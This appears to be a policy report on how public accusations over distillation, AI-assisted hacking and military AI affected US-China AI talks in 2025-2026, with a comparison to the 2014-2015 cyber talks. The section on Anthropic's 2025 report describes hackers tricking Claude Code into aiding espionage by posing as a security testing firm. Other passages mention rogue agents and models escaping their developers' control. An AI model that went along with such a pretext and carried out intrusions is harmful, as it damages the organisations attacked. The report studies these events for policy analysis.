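Xi then made a state visit to the United States from September 23 to 25. Late on the last night, the White House published its *Fact Sheet* (2026), which included both the incident line and a new AI dialogue. The Chinese version followed on September 26. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), published earlier on September 25, said the leaders had finished their summit without an AI agreement. It discussed the incident line only as something US officials had planned.

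The two texts are so similar that officials must have negotiated the wording together. In both, the dialogue is for exchanging views on "risks and benefits," and the governments agree to establish a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Apart from the name, the differences are small. As quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, the White House says the two countries "established" the dialogue, as if it already existed, while China says they agreed to establish it. The White House promised another exchange "by November 2026," which a meeting in October would have satisfied, while China promised one "in November 2026." Both call it the "next" exchange, which makes sense only if the New York talks count as the first.

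*China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists AI seventh, after tariffs and drug enforcement. The list includes nothing on distillation, sanctions or chips. Separately, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Two days later, Beijing described dialogue with the United States as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

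Neither government has explained in public how the channel will work. Bessent later said it should let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that the incidents would involve each country's own models. A model that escapes its developer's control would presumably qualify. But the governments have not set a threshold for alerts. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), they also have not said who will staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

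As described, the channel would be of little use in a dispute over distillation. A government would use it to report trouble with its own country's models, whereas a distillation complaint concerns what the other country's companies have done. The United States could in principle ask to add such complaints, but the safety channel would then carry accusations that China rejects in public, and China might become less willing to respond on it. Leaving distillation out may have been necessary to get the channel at all, or it may only have made the channel easier to agree on.

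Distillation could still come up in the dialogue itself, which is a better place for it. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, cited someone involved in the Chinese negotiations as saying that time had been very short in September and that the two sides would take up specific problems in November. The account expected them to work on common definitions of serious risk, rules for reporting incidents and bringing more countries into AI governance, but it did not list distillation. If time was the constraint, the advisory was not the reason the September agenda was thin.

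### Waiting for the November exchange

The governments were slow to give details of the next meeting. On October 8 a Bloomberg reporter asked Mao when it would take place and whether senior officials would attend. Mao referred the question to the responsible Chinese department, the news site Wallstreetcn reported in *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？外交部回应* (2026) ("When will the China-US AI dialogue hold its first meeting? The Foreign Ministry responds"). A Foreign Ministry diplomat had led the Chinese delegation in Geneva, but Mao's answer suggests that the ministry no longer runs the AI talks, which fits with the talks' move into the trade negotiations.

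Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue so far in the second week of November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said it was meant to protect both countries from the risks of AI and to prevent misunderstandings, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from Russian state media. The two sides would exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. But he also said that "our interests will not always coincide," as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). The arrangement did not commit either country to slow its development of AI.

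By discussing testing, the two countries could address the safety concerns about distillation without taking up the accusation of theft. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the China-US AI dialogue discuss next?"), published in the Chinese business publication Caixin, Gilad Abiri argued that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system. If both countries expected developers to check a model's safeguards before release, the check would also apply to distilled models, and nobody would need to settle where their abilities came from. The American companies that raised the complaint would still have their grievance about stolen work.

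On November 16, three days before Trump and Xi were to meet in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips. The new rules also covered data centers outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to AsiaOne. The data center rules probably mattered more to Chinese developers than another limit on buying chips. Bessent said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip it could still buy with a license, because it was trying to build its own. The restrictions followed a spying scandal around Nvidia, so it is hard to call them a punishment for distillation. But they did hurt Chinese AI companies, which none of the distillation accusations had done.

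On the same day, a reporter asked Mao whether another American move, an agreement on AI supply chains signed with nine other countries, would affect the leaders' meeting. Zeng (2026) reports in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* ("Foreign Ministry: the two sides are in communication about the leaders' meeting") that she said countries should not draw ideological lines in AI or form closed, exclusive blocs, and that all sides should work together to develop and govern it. She repeated that the two governments were in communication about the summit. The question was not about distillation, but like China's replies to the distillation charges, her answer raised an objection, appealed for cooperation and made no threat.

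The Shenzhen meeting went ahead on November 19, and the mood was warm. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xinhua attributed no remarks on AI to Trump. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global rules that could constrain the technology at the wider summit of Pacific leaders that day. Bessent afterward named an understanding on human involvement in military decisions as one of the trip's main achievements, and said the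 two leaders had not discussed the Nvidia spying allegations.

It is unclear whether the exchange that both governments had promised took place. Abiri's article of November 24 still described it as set for that month, which had six days left. If officials did not meet, the exchange would so far only be postponed, since neither government had announced a suspension. A short delay would also be weak evidence that the distillation dispute had caused it. The advisory was by then more than two months old, while the chip restrictions were new and the same officials were busy with a summit and a tariff negotiation.

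### Why the accusations did not stop the talks

The simplest explanation is that the accusations did China very little harm. Kratsios offered American companies help, the three agencies gave them advice, and Bessent threatened sanctions but apparently didn't impose them. This fits the idea that governments react more strongly to penalties than to words, but the case can't prove it, because Washington never combined a distillation accusation with a serious penalty.

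The chip restrictions come closest to a test, but a poor one. Xi did not cancel his Shenzhen meeting with Trump three days later, but he was also hosting more than a dozen other leaders, and snubbing Trump would have spoiled his own summit. Working-level talks are easier to cancel, so the November exchange would be better evidence of the restrictions' effect than the Shenzhen meeting, if it became known what happened to the exchange and why.

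It also helped that the United States accused companies rather than the Chinese government. Even in September, the agencies claimed only that the government had probably known about the copying. Beijing could dismiss the charge as an attack on successful businesses without defending its own conduct. If the United States had claimed that Chinese intelligence organized the copying, the charge would have been harder to dismiss, and Chinese officials would have found it more awkward to discuss AI safety with their accusers.

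Both leaders also wanted things from each other that had little to do with AI. Besides extending their trade truce, they were negotiating tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods, and Xi wanted American restraint over Taiwan. The quarrel over six companies was minor by comparison. This may be the strongest explanation, so the case shows only that AI talks can withstand accusations when both leaders are working to improve relations. It provides little evidence of what would happen if they were not.

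The talks may also have restrained the accusers. From May onward there was always a summit a few months ahead, and sanctions on a prominent Chinese company would have put it at risk. Bessent had more to lose from that than most. No public document shows that he held back for this reason, but American agencies kept publishing accusations without softening them while the Treasury did not impose the sanctions it controlled, which suggests he may have.

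The accusations may still have made the talks shallower. The September agreement was modest, since a warning line and an exchange of views require little trust. American officials who believed that Chinese companies were stealing from American laboratories had good reason to offer nothing that revealed more about the laboratories' models. But the Geneva talks of 2024 produced even less, without any public dispute over distillation. First agreements between rivals are usually modest, and China's negotiators attributed this one's limits to a lack of time. The planned exchange on testing should provide better evidence of any such effect, because fear of copying would hinder it more than any other part of the agenda.

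Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne lists tariff issues as their unfinished business, including the future of the trade truce, which expires on January 10, 2027. If the truce lapses, Bessent and He Lifeng may stop meeting, which could also halt the AI dialogue.

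## Accusations of AI-assisted cyberattack and of military misuse

US and Chinese negotiators could leave distillation off their agenda in 2026, because two governments can discuss AI accidents without settling who copied whose model. They can't leave out cyberattacks and weapons as easily, because AI-directed hacking and the military use of AI are among the dangers that safety talks are meant to reduce. An accusation about either one therefore concerns the subject of the talks.

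### The spying campaign that Anthropic reported

On November 13, 2025, Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude to spy on companies and governments. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the hackers targeted about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic had noticed suspicious activity in mid-September. Over the next ten days it closed the accounts involved, warned the affected organizations and shared what it learned with the authorities.

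The hackers used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can carry out programming tasks on its own. They tricked it into helping by posing as a security firm testing defenses. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work, so the hackers had to check its results.

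The estimate of Claude's share of the attack and the attribution to China rest on different evidence. Anthropic is well placed to judge how much Claude did because it can count the requests in its own logs, although it had to correct an exaggerated figure for the attack's speed a day after publishing it. The logs are much less useful for showing who employs the person sending the requests. Anthropic had "high confidence" that the group was state-sponsored but did not disclose how it had identified the hackers or which organizations they had targeted, according to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025).

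Anthropic described the operation as well-resourced and professionally coordinated, which suggests a state, but such signs are becoming less reliable. In September 2026 the company reported that a Chinese-speaking group had used Claude to find previously unknown flaws in a major security product. It identified two of the operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). If students can do this with a good model, technical skill is weak evidence that a government was involved.

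China denied the 2025 charge the next day, when a Bloomberg reporter asked about it. Lin Jian, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said he was not familiar with the details, called the accusation groundless and rejected "smears under the pretext of cybersecurity," according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025* (2025). He announced no countermeasure. His answer about Anthropic was routine compared with his far harsher remarks at the same press conference about Japan, whose prime minister had made comments that China took as a threat to intervene over Taiwan. The ministry had summoned Japan's ambassador the night before, and Lin warned of a "head-on blow" to anyone who challenged China's bottom line.

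### Whether Washington adopted the charge

Members of Congress responded to Anthropic's finding within two weeks. In a letter of November 26, the chairmen of the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) and two of its subcommittees asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify about the campaign. They treated China's responsibility as established, but the letter's footnotes cite only Anthropic's report and a Wall Street Journal article.

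The following week Hassan and Ernst (2025), a Democratic and a Republican senator, wrote to Sean Cairncross, the president's National Cyber Director, to ask which agencies were investigating and whether the hackers had targeted any part of the US government. Their questions suggest that the administration had not yet published its own findings.

The executive branch does not appear to have made the charge itself. Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, could have made it in March 2026, when she presented the annual threat assessment to the Senate. In her remarks, published as ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), she named China and Russia as the most persistent cyber threats. But her example of hackers using AI was an extortion campaign from August 2025, which she blamed only on "cyber actors." This example is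 only suggestive, because her remarks summarized a longer document.

She may have stayed silent because American intelligence agencies had not confirmed the attribution, or because the administration did not want a quarrel. Trump and Xi had agreed on a trade truce in South Korea two weeks before Anthropic published its report. The US government, which conducts diplomacy with China, made no demand and imposed no penalty over the accusation.

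Anthropic's report also came when there were no official AI talks for China to cancel. The report did not prevent the May 2026 agreement to start new ones, but it was a company's accusation that the White House did not take up, so it is weak evidence of the effect an official accusation would have.

### China's charges against the United States

Chinese officials regularly accuse the United States of hacking, but these accusations have usually not involved AI. In August 2025 the Cyber Security Association of China said in a report that the US government had attacked China through several other countries, including Germany and Singapore. Guo Jiakun, another Foreign Ministry spokesperson, called the report the "latest evidence" of malicious American cyberattacks (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on cases of cyberattacks*, 2025).

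That October, the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, accused the US National Security Agency of breaking into the center that keeps China's standard time. Fortune (2025) reported that the ministry described 42 "special cyberattack weapons" and said it had evidence but did not publish it. AI does not appear to have featured in either accusation. China criticizes Washington for making serious accusations without publishing proof, but it did the same here.

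AI became part of the dispute on March 3, 2026. The press had reported that the Pentagon was talking to AI companies about tools that would automatically search China's power grids and other networks for weaknesses to exploit in a war. Asked about this, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning replied that the United States had been attacking China's critical infrastructure "even before the development of AI." She also objected that Washington asks technology companies to serve its "geopolitical, political and military targets" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks*, 2026).

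Mao combined two charges of different strength. She asserted the older hacking as fact, but by her own account it did not depend on AI. For the AI charge, she relied on news reports about what the Pentagon was planning. She added that China had conveyed its "deep concern" to the United States through several channels, so the public complaint accompanied private diplomacy. Two months later, the governments agreed to start AI talks.

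Mao spoke a few days after the United States went to war with Iran, but her answer was about China's own networks. During the war, Gabbard told the Senate that AI had been used in recent conflicts "to influence targeting and streamline decision-making." She did not say which conflicts or which militaries. Accusations about AI in war are even harder to prove than accusations about hacking. An accuser who blames AI for a wrongful strike has to know what the software recommended and what the officers did with the recommendation, and the military that carried out the strike holds those records.

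In mid-September 2026, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an article on the risks of AI. He named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, and also raised concerns about AI's effect on military operations. But Martin pointed out that Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China, or mention China's own hacking. The article appeared about a week after the American advisory on distillation and just before the AI talks in New York. If Chen had wanted to disrupt those talks, he could have made a much more damaging accusation.

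### How cyberattacks reached the agenda

American agencies had continued to accuse Chinese hackers while officials prepared those talks. On August 26, the FBI, NSA and Cyber National Mission Force issued the advisory *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026). It described a group whose tools help hackers hide their location and attack government, communications and defense industry networks. The agencies' summary called the group "China-linked," a term that does not directly blame the Chinese government, and did not mention AI.

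Days later, Reuters reported that the United States wanted to discuss cooperating with China to monitor AI-directed cyberattacks. According to the version in Deccan Chronicle, *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026), American officials had floated the idea of asking AI labs in both countries to "police themselves" and share information that could prevent such attacks. Stan (2026), in *What the US-China AI talks are really about*, cited a Nikkei Asia report that curbing these attacks topped the American list for Trump's September meeting with Xi. Beijing wanted to use the same meeting to reopen discussion of chip export controls. All of this came from anonymous sources, and neither agenda was final.

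The phrase "AI-directed cyberattacks" covers attacks by government hackers, criminals, and AI agents acting without anyone's permission. Stan connected the agenda item to two months of news about rogue agents rather than to Chinese spying. The United States could therefore raise the subject as a shared problem, using embarrassing examples from its own companies, and China could discuss it without answering for its own hackers.

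Asking labs to police themselves would extend what Anthropic did in 2025. A company that runs a model on its own servers can spot suspicious requests, close accounts and warn others. Many Chinese developers can't do this, because people run downloaded copies of their models. The proposal would work better for the leading American companies than for much of the Chinese industry. Labs in either country would also find it hard to report hackers who worked for their own government.

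The agreement that followed created a warning line between governments rather than the proposed exchange between labs. Mutual suspicion may have narrowed the talks, or the exchange may have been only an early idea, described by one anonymous source, that neither side pursued.

A case like the one Anthropic reported would also fit awkwardly into the new incident channel. Because Claude is an American model, the United States would give the warning, alerting the Chinese government to hackers it suspected of working for that government.

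### Human control of nuclear weapons

The United States and China had already reached one understanding on military AI during a dispute over hacking. In May 2024 a State Department official, Paul Dean, publicly urged China and Russia to match American, British and French commitments that humans, not AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. He did not accuse either country of giving AI that power.

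When Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024, they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons," and both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. Three days earlier, American agencies had accused hackers affiliated with China of breaking into several US telecommunications companies. According to the Chinese account, Xi said at the meeting that no evidence supported claims of Chinese cyberattacks.

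The quarrel and the agreement took place in the same meeting but were about different things. Nobody had accused China of letting AI control its nuclear weapons, so Xi could make the commitment without seeming to give in to an accusation. The commitment also required little of either side. Neither wants a machine to start a nuclear war, and the understanding did not define "control" or provide any way to verify compliance. Read literally, it would allow a president to order a launch because a faulty AI system reported incoming missiles, since a human would still have made the decision.

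### The Shenzhen understanding

The understanding reached in Shenzhen two years later was broader and followed an accusation that did involve AI. In October 2026 hackers tampered with refrigeration systems in France and spoiled food at about 700 supermarkets and grocery stores. They also hit several public blood banks, according to *歐洲超市冰箱遭大規模網攻 美財長指伊朗人用中國AI模型犯案* ("Large cyberattack hits refrigerators in European supermarkets; US treasury secretary says Iranians used a Chinese AI model") (張, 2026). France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but Iran denied it.

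On November 12, a week before Trump was to meet Xi, Bessent linked the cyberattacks to China. "That was a Chinese model," he told the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington. He called Chinese models dangerous, saying they lacked guardrails. In *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Yin (2026) objected that Bessent had presented no technical evidence. The objection was fair, since *Bessent Warns Of Dangers Of Chinese AI* (International Business Times, 2026) also noted that nobody had independently substantiated the claim.

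Such a claim is hard to prove. When hackers use a model through its developer's servers, the developer has logs, as Anthropic did. When they run a downloaded copy on their own computers, investigators may have to seize the computers or look for traces in the code the hackers leave behind. Even if Bessent was right about the model, it was Iran that was accused of the attack, while his complaint against China was that its developers had released an unsafe product.

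As with the safety complaint about distillation, China could agree to better safeguards without admitting wrongdoing. Guancha, a Chinese news site, ridiculed the speech but repeated an earlier Foreign Ministry statement that countries should strengthen dialogue and write new rules because AI affects cybersecurity. Meanwhile, 張 reported that Bessent was planning to discuss AI with He Lifeng in Shenzhen.

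In a television interview the day after Trump and Xi met, Bessent described their understanding on military AI in two ways, according to AsiaOne. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. Later he said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The first version would prohibit a drone from choosing and attacking a single target on its own, but the second would presumably allow it, because one strike is not a major operation.

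"Involved" is also weaker than "control," the word in the Lima text. It could describe an officer who examines each target, or one who approves a list of hundreds in a few minutes. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). A 2012 Pentagon directive had already set a similar rule for American forces, requiring that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

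The closest Chinese counterpart to Bessent's account is Xinhua's report of the meeting, in which Xi said the two countries should keep AI under human control. This is compatible with Bessent's account, but it is one leader's general statement, not an agreed rule about military decisions. In Lima, by contrast, both governments had published the same commitment. The details of the Shenzhen understanding come largely from an American official who wanted to present the trip as a success.

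In the same interview, Bessent repeated his complaint about the use of Chinese models in cyberattacks, but he treated it as separate from the understanding. That separation is hard to maintain because hacking and military operations overlap. Shutting down a country's power grid during a war is surely a major military operation, and the Pentagon plans that Mao had complained about in March were reportedly preparations for such an operation.

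Even if the understanding applies to such attacks, it may not prevent many of them. The hackers in Anthropic's report left most of the work to Claude but made the important decisions themselves. A cyberattack run that way would satisfy a rule that requires only human involvement.

### Whether a shared subject helps or harms the talks

When an accusation concerns the subject of the talks, the accused government can do more than deny it. China can reject a charge of AI-assisted spying and still discuss how to detect criminals who use AI or which safeguards developers should build in. Each government also accuses the other, so neither has to attend only as the accused. Neutral wording, like that of the American agenda in September, is therefore useful to both.

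Cooperation against cyberattacks requires each side to show how it detects them and where it is vulnerable. A government that suspects the other of being the attacker has good reason to refuse, because sharing its methods would help the attacker avoid detection. Anthropic did not tell the public how it had identified the hackers, and American officials would have more reason to keep such methods from China. Chinese officials who believe the Pentagon is searching their power grid for flaws will not want to discuss those flaws with Americans.

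Accusations are therefore likely to push these talks toward threats from third parties, such as criminals and rogue agents. Neither government seems likely to stop using AI for espionage. In their 2015 agreement on hacking, the two countries promised not to steal trade secrets for commercial gain, but they did not restrict ordinary spying. A dialogue limited to third-party threats could still prevent serious harm, but it would not address the conduct each side complains about most.

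The Lima and Shenzhen understandings are only modest evidence that such accusations are harmless. Neither the telecommunications accusation nor Bessent's remark about the supermarkets came with a penalty when the leaders met, and both understandings required little beyond what the governments were already willing to do. Sharing information about actual attacks would be a harder test, because American officials would have to decide whether to show China the kind of evidence they withhold when they accuse it in public.

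## US-China cyber talks after the 2014 indictments

The American accusations about AI came with few penalties, so an older dispute over hacking is a better guide to how China reacts to penalties. On May 19, 2014, the United States indicted five Chinese military officers for stealing business secrets, and China suspended the two governments' cyber talks the same day. In September 2015, when American sanctions appeared close, China agreed not to steal trade secrets by hacking, and the two countries set up new talks at a higher level. Neither episode involved AI, but the American complaint that China was taking companies' technology was much like the later one about distillation.

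### The working group of 2013

The two governments set up a working group on cybersecurity in April 2013, after months of publicity about Chinese hacking. That February, the American security company Mandiant had traced years of theft from businesses to Unit 61398 of China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). In May, the Pentagon directly accused the Chinese government and military of hacking American networks in its annual report to Congress. China's Foreign Ministry called such accusations groundless, according to *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study by FireEye, the security company that later bought Mandiant.

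The group still held its first meeting on July 8. Christopher Painter, who coordinated cyber policy at the State Department, led the American side and Dai Bing of the Foreign Ministry the Chinese, according to the BBC's *US-China cyber security working group meets*. By then China had its own grievance. In June Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency contractor, had told a Hong Kong newspaper that the agency had conducted more than 61,000 hacking operations worldwide, many against targets in Hong Kong and mainland China.

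In the summer of 2013, each government had reason to regard the other as a hacker, but they kept talking and made some progress. At the United Nations in June, China accepted that existing international law, including the law of armed conflict, applies in cyberspace. It had previously opposed that position, the Arms Control Association (2013) reported. Neither government had yet penalized the other for the hacking it complained about.

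### The indictment and the suspension

The Justice Department charged five officers of Unit 61398 with hacking, or helping to hack, five companies and a labor union between 2006 and 2014. The department's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations* lists 31 counts, including economic espionage, which carries up to 15 years in prison. These were the first criminal charges the United States had brought against state actors for this kind of hacking.

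The indictment was more specific than most public accusations of state hacking. Prosecutors said that in 2010, while Westinghouse was building four nuclear power plants in China and negotiating with a Chinese state-owned company, one officer stole its designs for pipes. Another officer allegedly helped take cost figures and lawyers' messages from SolarWorld, a solar panel maker, at about the time the Commerce Department found that its Chinese competitors were selling below fair value. Unlike the details of an ordinary spying case, these tied the alleged thefts to Chinese companies that could profit from them. But no jury weighed the evidence, because the officers stayed out of reach in China.

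The penalty was light in practice, because the officers could avoid arrest by staying out of the United States and countries that might extradite them. But the charges publicly accused serving officers of theft, and Washington offered China no way to get them dropped. David Hickton, the federal prosecutor whose office brought the case, said only that "this 21st century burglary has to stop."

In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China Reacts Strongly to US Announcement of Indictment Against Chinese Personnel* (2014), spokesperson Qin Gang said the United States had fabricated the facts and demanded that it withdraw the indictment. He denied that the Chinese government or military had ever stolen trade secrets by hacking. He also announced that China was suspending the working group's activities, citing a "lack of sincerity" on the American side about solving cyber problems through dialogue.

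The indictment almost certainly caused the suspension. Qin also complained at length about American surveillance, but Snowden's disclosures were almost a year old by then, and China had attended the working group's first meeting a month after they began. China also halted only the cyber talks. In July 2014 Secretary of State John Kerry went to Beijing for the two countries' annual high-level dialogue, where American officials hoped to revive the working group but "came home empty-handed," according to FCW's *No thawing of cyber tensions on Kerry's Beijing trip* (2014). A general decline in relations would probably have affected Kerry's meetings too. It is hard to say whether China objected more to the criminal charges or to the public naming of its officers.

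The suspension did little harm to China but deprived the United States of a place to complain in private. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, counted that loss as a drawback of the indictment. Positions also hardened. American officials distinguished between spying on governments, which they said every country does, and stealing secrets to help companies. In June 2014, a Chinese vice foreign minister, Li Baodong, rejected that distinction and accused "an individual country" of double standards, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

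### A threat of sanctions before a state visit

On April 1, 2015, President Obama introduced a stronger penalty than indictment. The White House's *Executive Order 13694* (2015) let the Treasury freeze the American assets of foreign hackers who posed a significant threat to the country's security or economy, and barred them from entering the United States. It also covered companies that knowingly used trade secrets stolen by hackers. Sanctions are a far greater threat to a Chinese exporter that depends on American banks and customers than an indictment is to an army officer. The order named no country, and the Treasury sanctioned no one under it at first.

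That June the US Office of Personnel Management, which keeps records on federal employees, disclosed two breaches. Hackers had taken data on about 4.2 million current and former employees and, separately, records from the background investigations of 21.5 million people. The stolen records included fingerprints and could help a foreign government identify American spies or recruit its own. James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, called China the "leading suspect," according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber Intrusion into U.S. Office of Personnel Management*. But he also expressed grudging admiration for the hackers and said the United States would not have hesitated if given the same opportunity.

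American officials regarded the breach as ordinary intelligence gathering, so criminal charges were unlikely. China said the speculation about its role was neither "responsible nor scientific." Suspicion of China was already widespread in late June, when the two governments held their annual high-level dialogue in Washington. They discussed cyber issues but announced no progress. The breach probably harmed American security more than the theft of pipe designs did, but the accusation was informal and carried no penalty, and the dialogue went ahead.

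The administration reserved its threat of sanctions for commercial theft. Paletta and Davis (2015) reported on August 31, in *White House Readying Sanctions Plan Against Chinese Firms for Cybertheft*, that officials expected to sanction about five Chinese companies that had benefited from stolen secrets but had not made a final decision. Xi Jinping was due in Washington for a state visit in less than four weeks, and some critics wanted Obama to cancel the visit. Obama's national security adviser, Susan Rice, argued that by canceling meetings "we would only be punishing ourselves," according to GW Today's *National Security Advisor Susan Rice Addresses U.S.-China Relationship*.

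On September 9 Meng Jianzhu, who oversaw China's domestic security agencies, arrived in Washington as Xi's special envoy. Over four days he met the FBI director, the secretary of homeland security and Rice, according to The American Presidency Project's *Readout of Senior Administration Officials' Meeting* (2015). The Los Angeles Times (2017) later reported that he carried a message from Xi about what China was willing to stop. China's Foreign Ministry said less at the time, describing Meng as calling for more trust and cooperation on cybersecurity, according to The Diplomat (2015).

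The two sides negotiated through the night of September 11 and reached "substantial agreement," according to an anonymous official whose account Fortune (2015) repeated. The White House put the sanctions on hold but kept them available. On September 16, Obama still told business leaders that he was ready to take "countervailing actions" against China, though he hoped to resolve the matter "short of that," Davis (2015) reported in The New York Times. China had meanwhile arrested a handful of hackers at American urging, according to press reports.

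### The agreement of September 2015

Obama and Xi announced their agreement on September 25. According to the White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015), the main pledge was that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal intellectual property, including trade secrets, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" to companies or industries.

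The pledge's intent requirement excludes a great deal of spying. A government that breaks into an aircraft manufacturer to study a foreign air force's planes breaks the pledge only if it also intends to help its own manufacturers. The theft of the federal personnel records would not have broken it either.

*U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* (Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues, 2015), written for Congress, noted that China appeared to be accepting for the first time the American distinction between hacking for security and hacking for profit. Li had rejected that distinction only 15 months earlier. But China did not have to admit to anything. It had always denied stealing trade secrets, even in the statement that suspended the working group, so promising not to steal them was consistent with its earlier position.

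The governments also agreed to hold a ministerial dialogue on cybercrime twice a year. Ministers would review how quickly and how well each country answered the other's requests for help with hacking cases, and either side could use a hotline to escalate problems with those requests. A separate group of senior experts would discuss rules for how states should behave in cyberspace.

The 2015 dialogue gave the United States a private place to raise accusations and press for answers. The AI incident channel of 2026 does not seem designed for that purpose. The dialogue was closer to a compliance commission, although it rested on a political agreement rather than a treaty and could not rule on who was right.

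Obama remained cautious, saying at a joint news conference that the question was whether words would be "followed by actions" (The American Presidency Project, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China*, 2015). He said he would still use sanctions where the government had proof. Xi asked the United States to raise its concerns through existing channels and not to politicize the issue, roughly what China had wanted before the indictment.

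### Whether the hacking fell

The most detailed public evidence on compliance is the FireEye study of June 2016. FireEye looked at 72 groups that it suspected were based in China or supported Chinese state interests. In records from its investigations and from the customer systems it monitored, it found 262 cases since early 2013 in which these groups had broken into a network, 182 of them in the United States and 80 in 25 other countries.

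The monthly number fell from more than 60 in February 2013 to a handful in April 2016, according to a news report reposted by the blog China Watch Canada (2016). *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), a Reuters story in Fortune, put the fall at 90 percent in two years, and security executives and government advisers said China appeared to be keeping its promise.

But the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before China made the promise, so the agreement can't have started it, though it may have helped keep the numbers down. Activity dropped again shortly before Xi's visit, which FireEye thought might have been a deliberate effort to avoid bad publicity.

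The decline may also look larger than it was. FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, so a group that learned to hide would drop out of its count even if it was still active. Some groups did adapt. In late 2014, one group developed replacements for one of its favorite tools after a published report exposed it. Others shifted from American targets to Taiwan, India and Japan, which lowered the American count but not necessarily the total amount of Chinese hacking. Still, FireEye saw no coordinated change in methods, and without one, dozens of groups would be unlikely to become much harder to detect at about the same time.

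Xi's domestic reforms offer another explanation. He was bringing military hackers under central control, and his anti-corruption campaign targeted officials who used state resources for their own purposes. Military hacking had become entangled with commercial work. According to the 2014 indictment, Unit 61398 had assigned one officer to build a "secret" database of business intelligence for a state-owned company. If Xi wanted disciplined armed forces, he had reason to end such work regardless of what the United States wanted.

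The largest reorganization, which put cyber operations under a new Strategic Support Force, came on December 31, 2015, about 18 months after the decline began. The anti-corruption campaign was under way by early 2013, so it could have contributed from the start. The indictment fits the timing most closely, since the decline began soon after it. American officials said in late 2015 that the Chinese military had scaled back its economic spying after the charges, but they had an interest in showing that their policy had worked. FireEye credited Xi's reforms, public exposure and American pressure together, and its figures don't show how much each contributed.

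The hacking did not stop either. Between September 2015 and June 2016, FireEye saw 13 of the groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. At one American technology company, hackers gathered data on navigational software, apparently to copy it out of the network. Both an air force and a commercial manufacturer could use such data, so even a proven theft would not necessarily violate the pledge. Investigators would have to find out who received the data and why.

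This ambiguity made the agreement easier to sign but also made it harder to enforce. In April 2018 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reported fairly little evidence of blatant violations, given how the two governments had worded the pledge. It also warned that the wording created a gray area in which violations were difficult to demonstrate (CNAS, 2018).

### New charges and the end of the dialogue

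Later in 2018 the US government brought new charges against Chinese hackers, but not all of them are evidence that China broke the agreement. In October the Justice Department accused Chinese intelligence officers and their recruits of stealing jet engine technology. The hacking it described had ended by May 2015, before the agreement was made.

The indictment of December 20 was more damaging. Prosecutors accused Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong of working with China's Ministry of State Security in a hacking campaign that lasted into 2018. The hackers allegedly broke into companies that run computer networks for other businesses, then used that access to reach those businesses. Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said the conduct violated China's 2015 commitment. China denied the charges, and no court has tried the two men.

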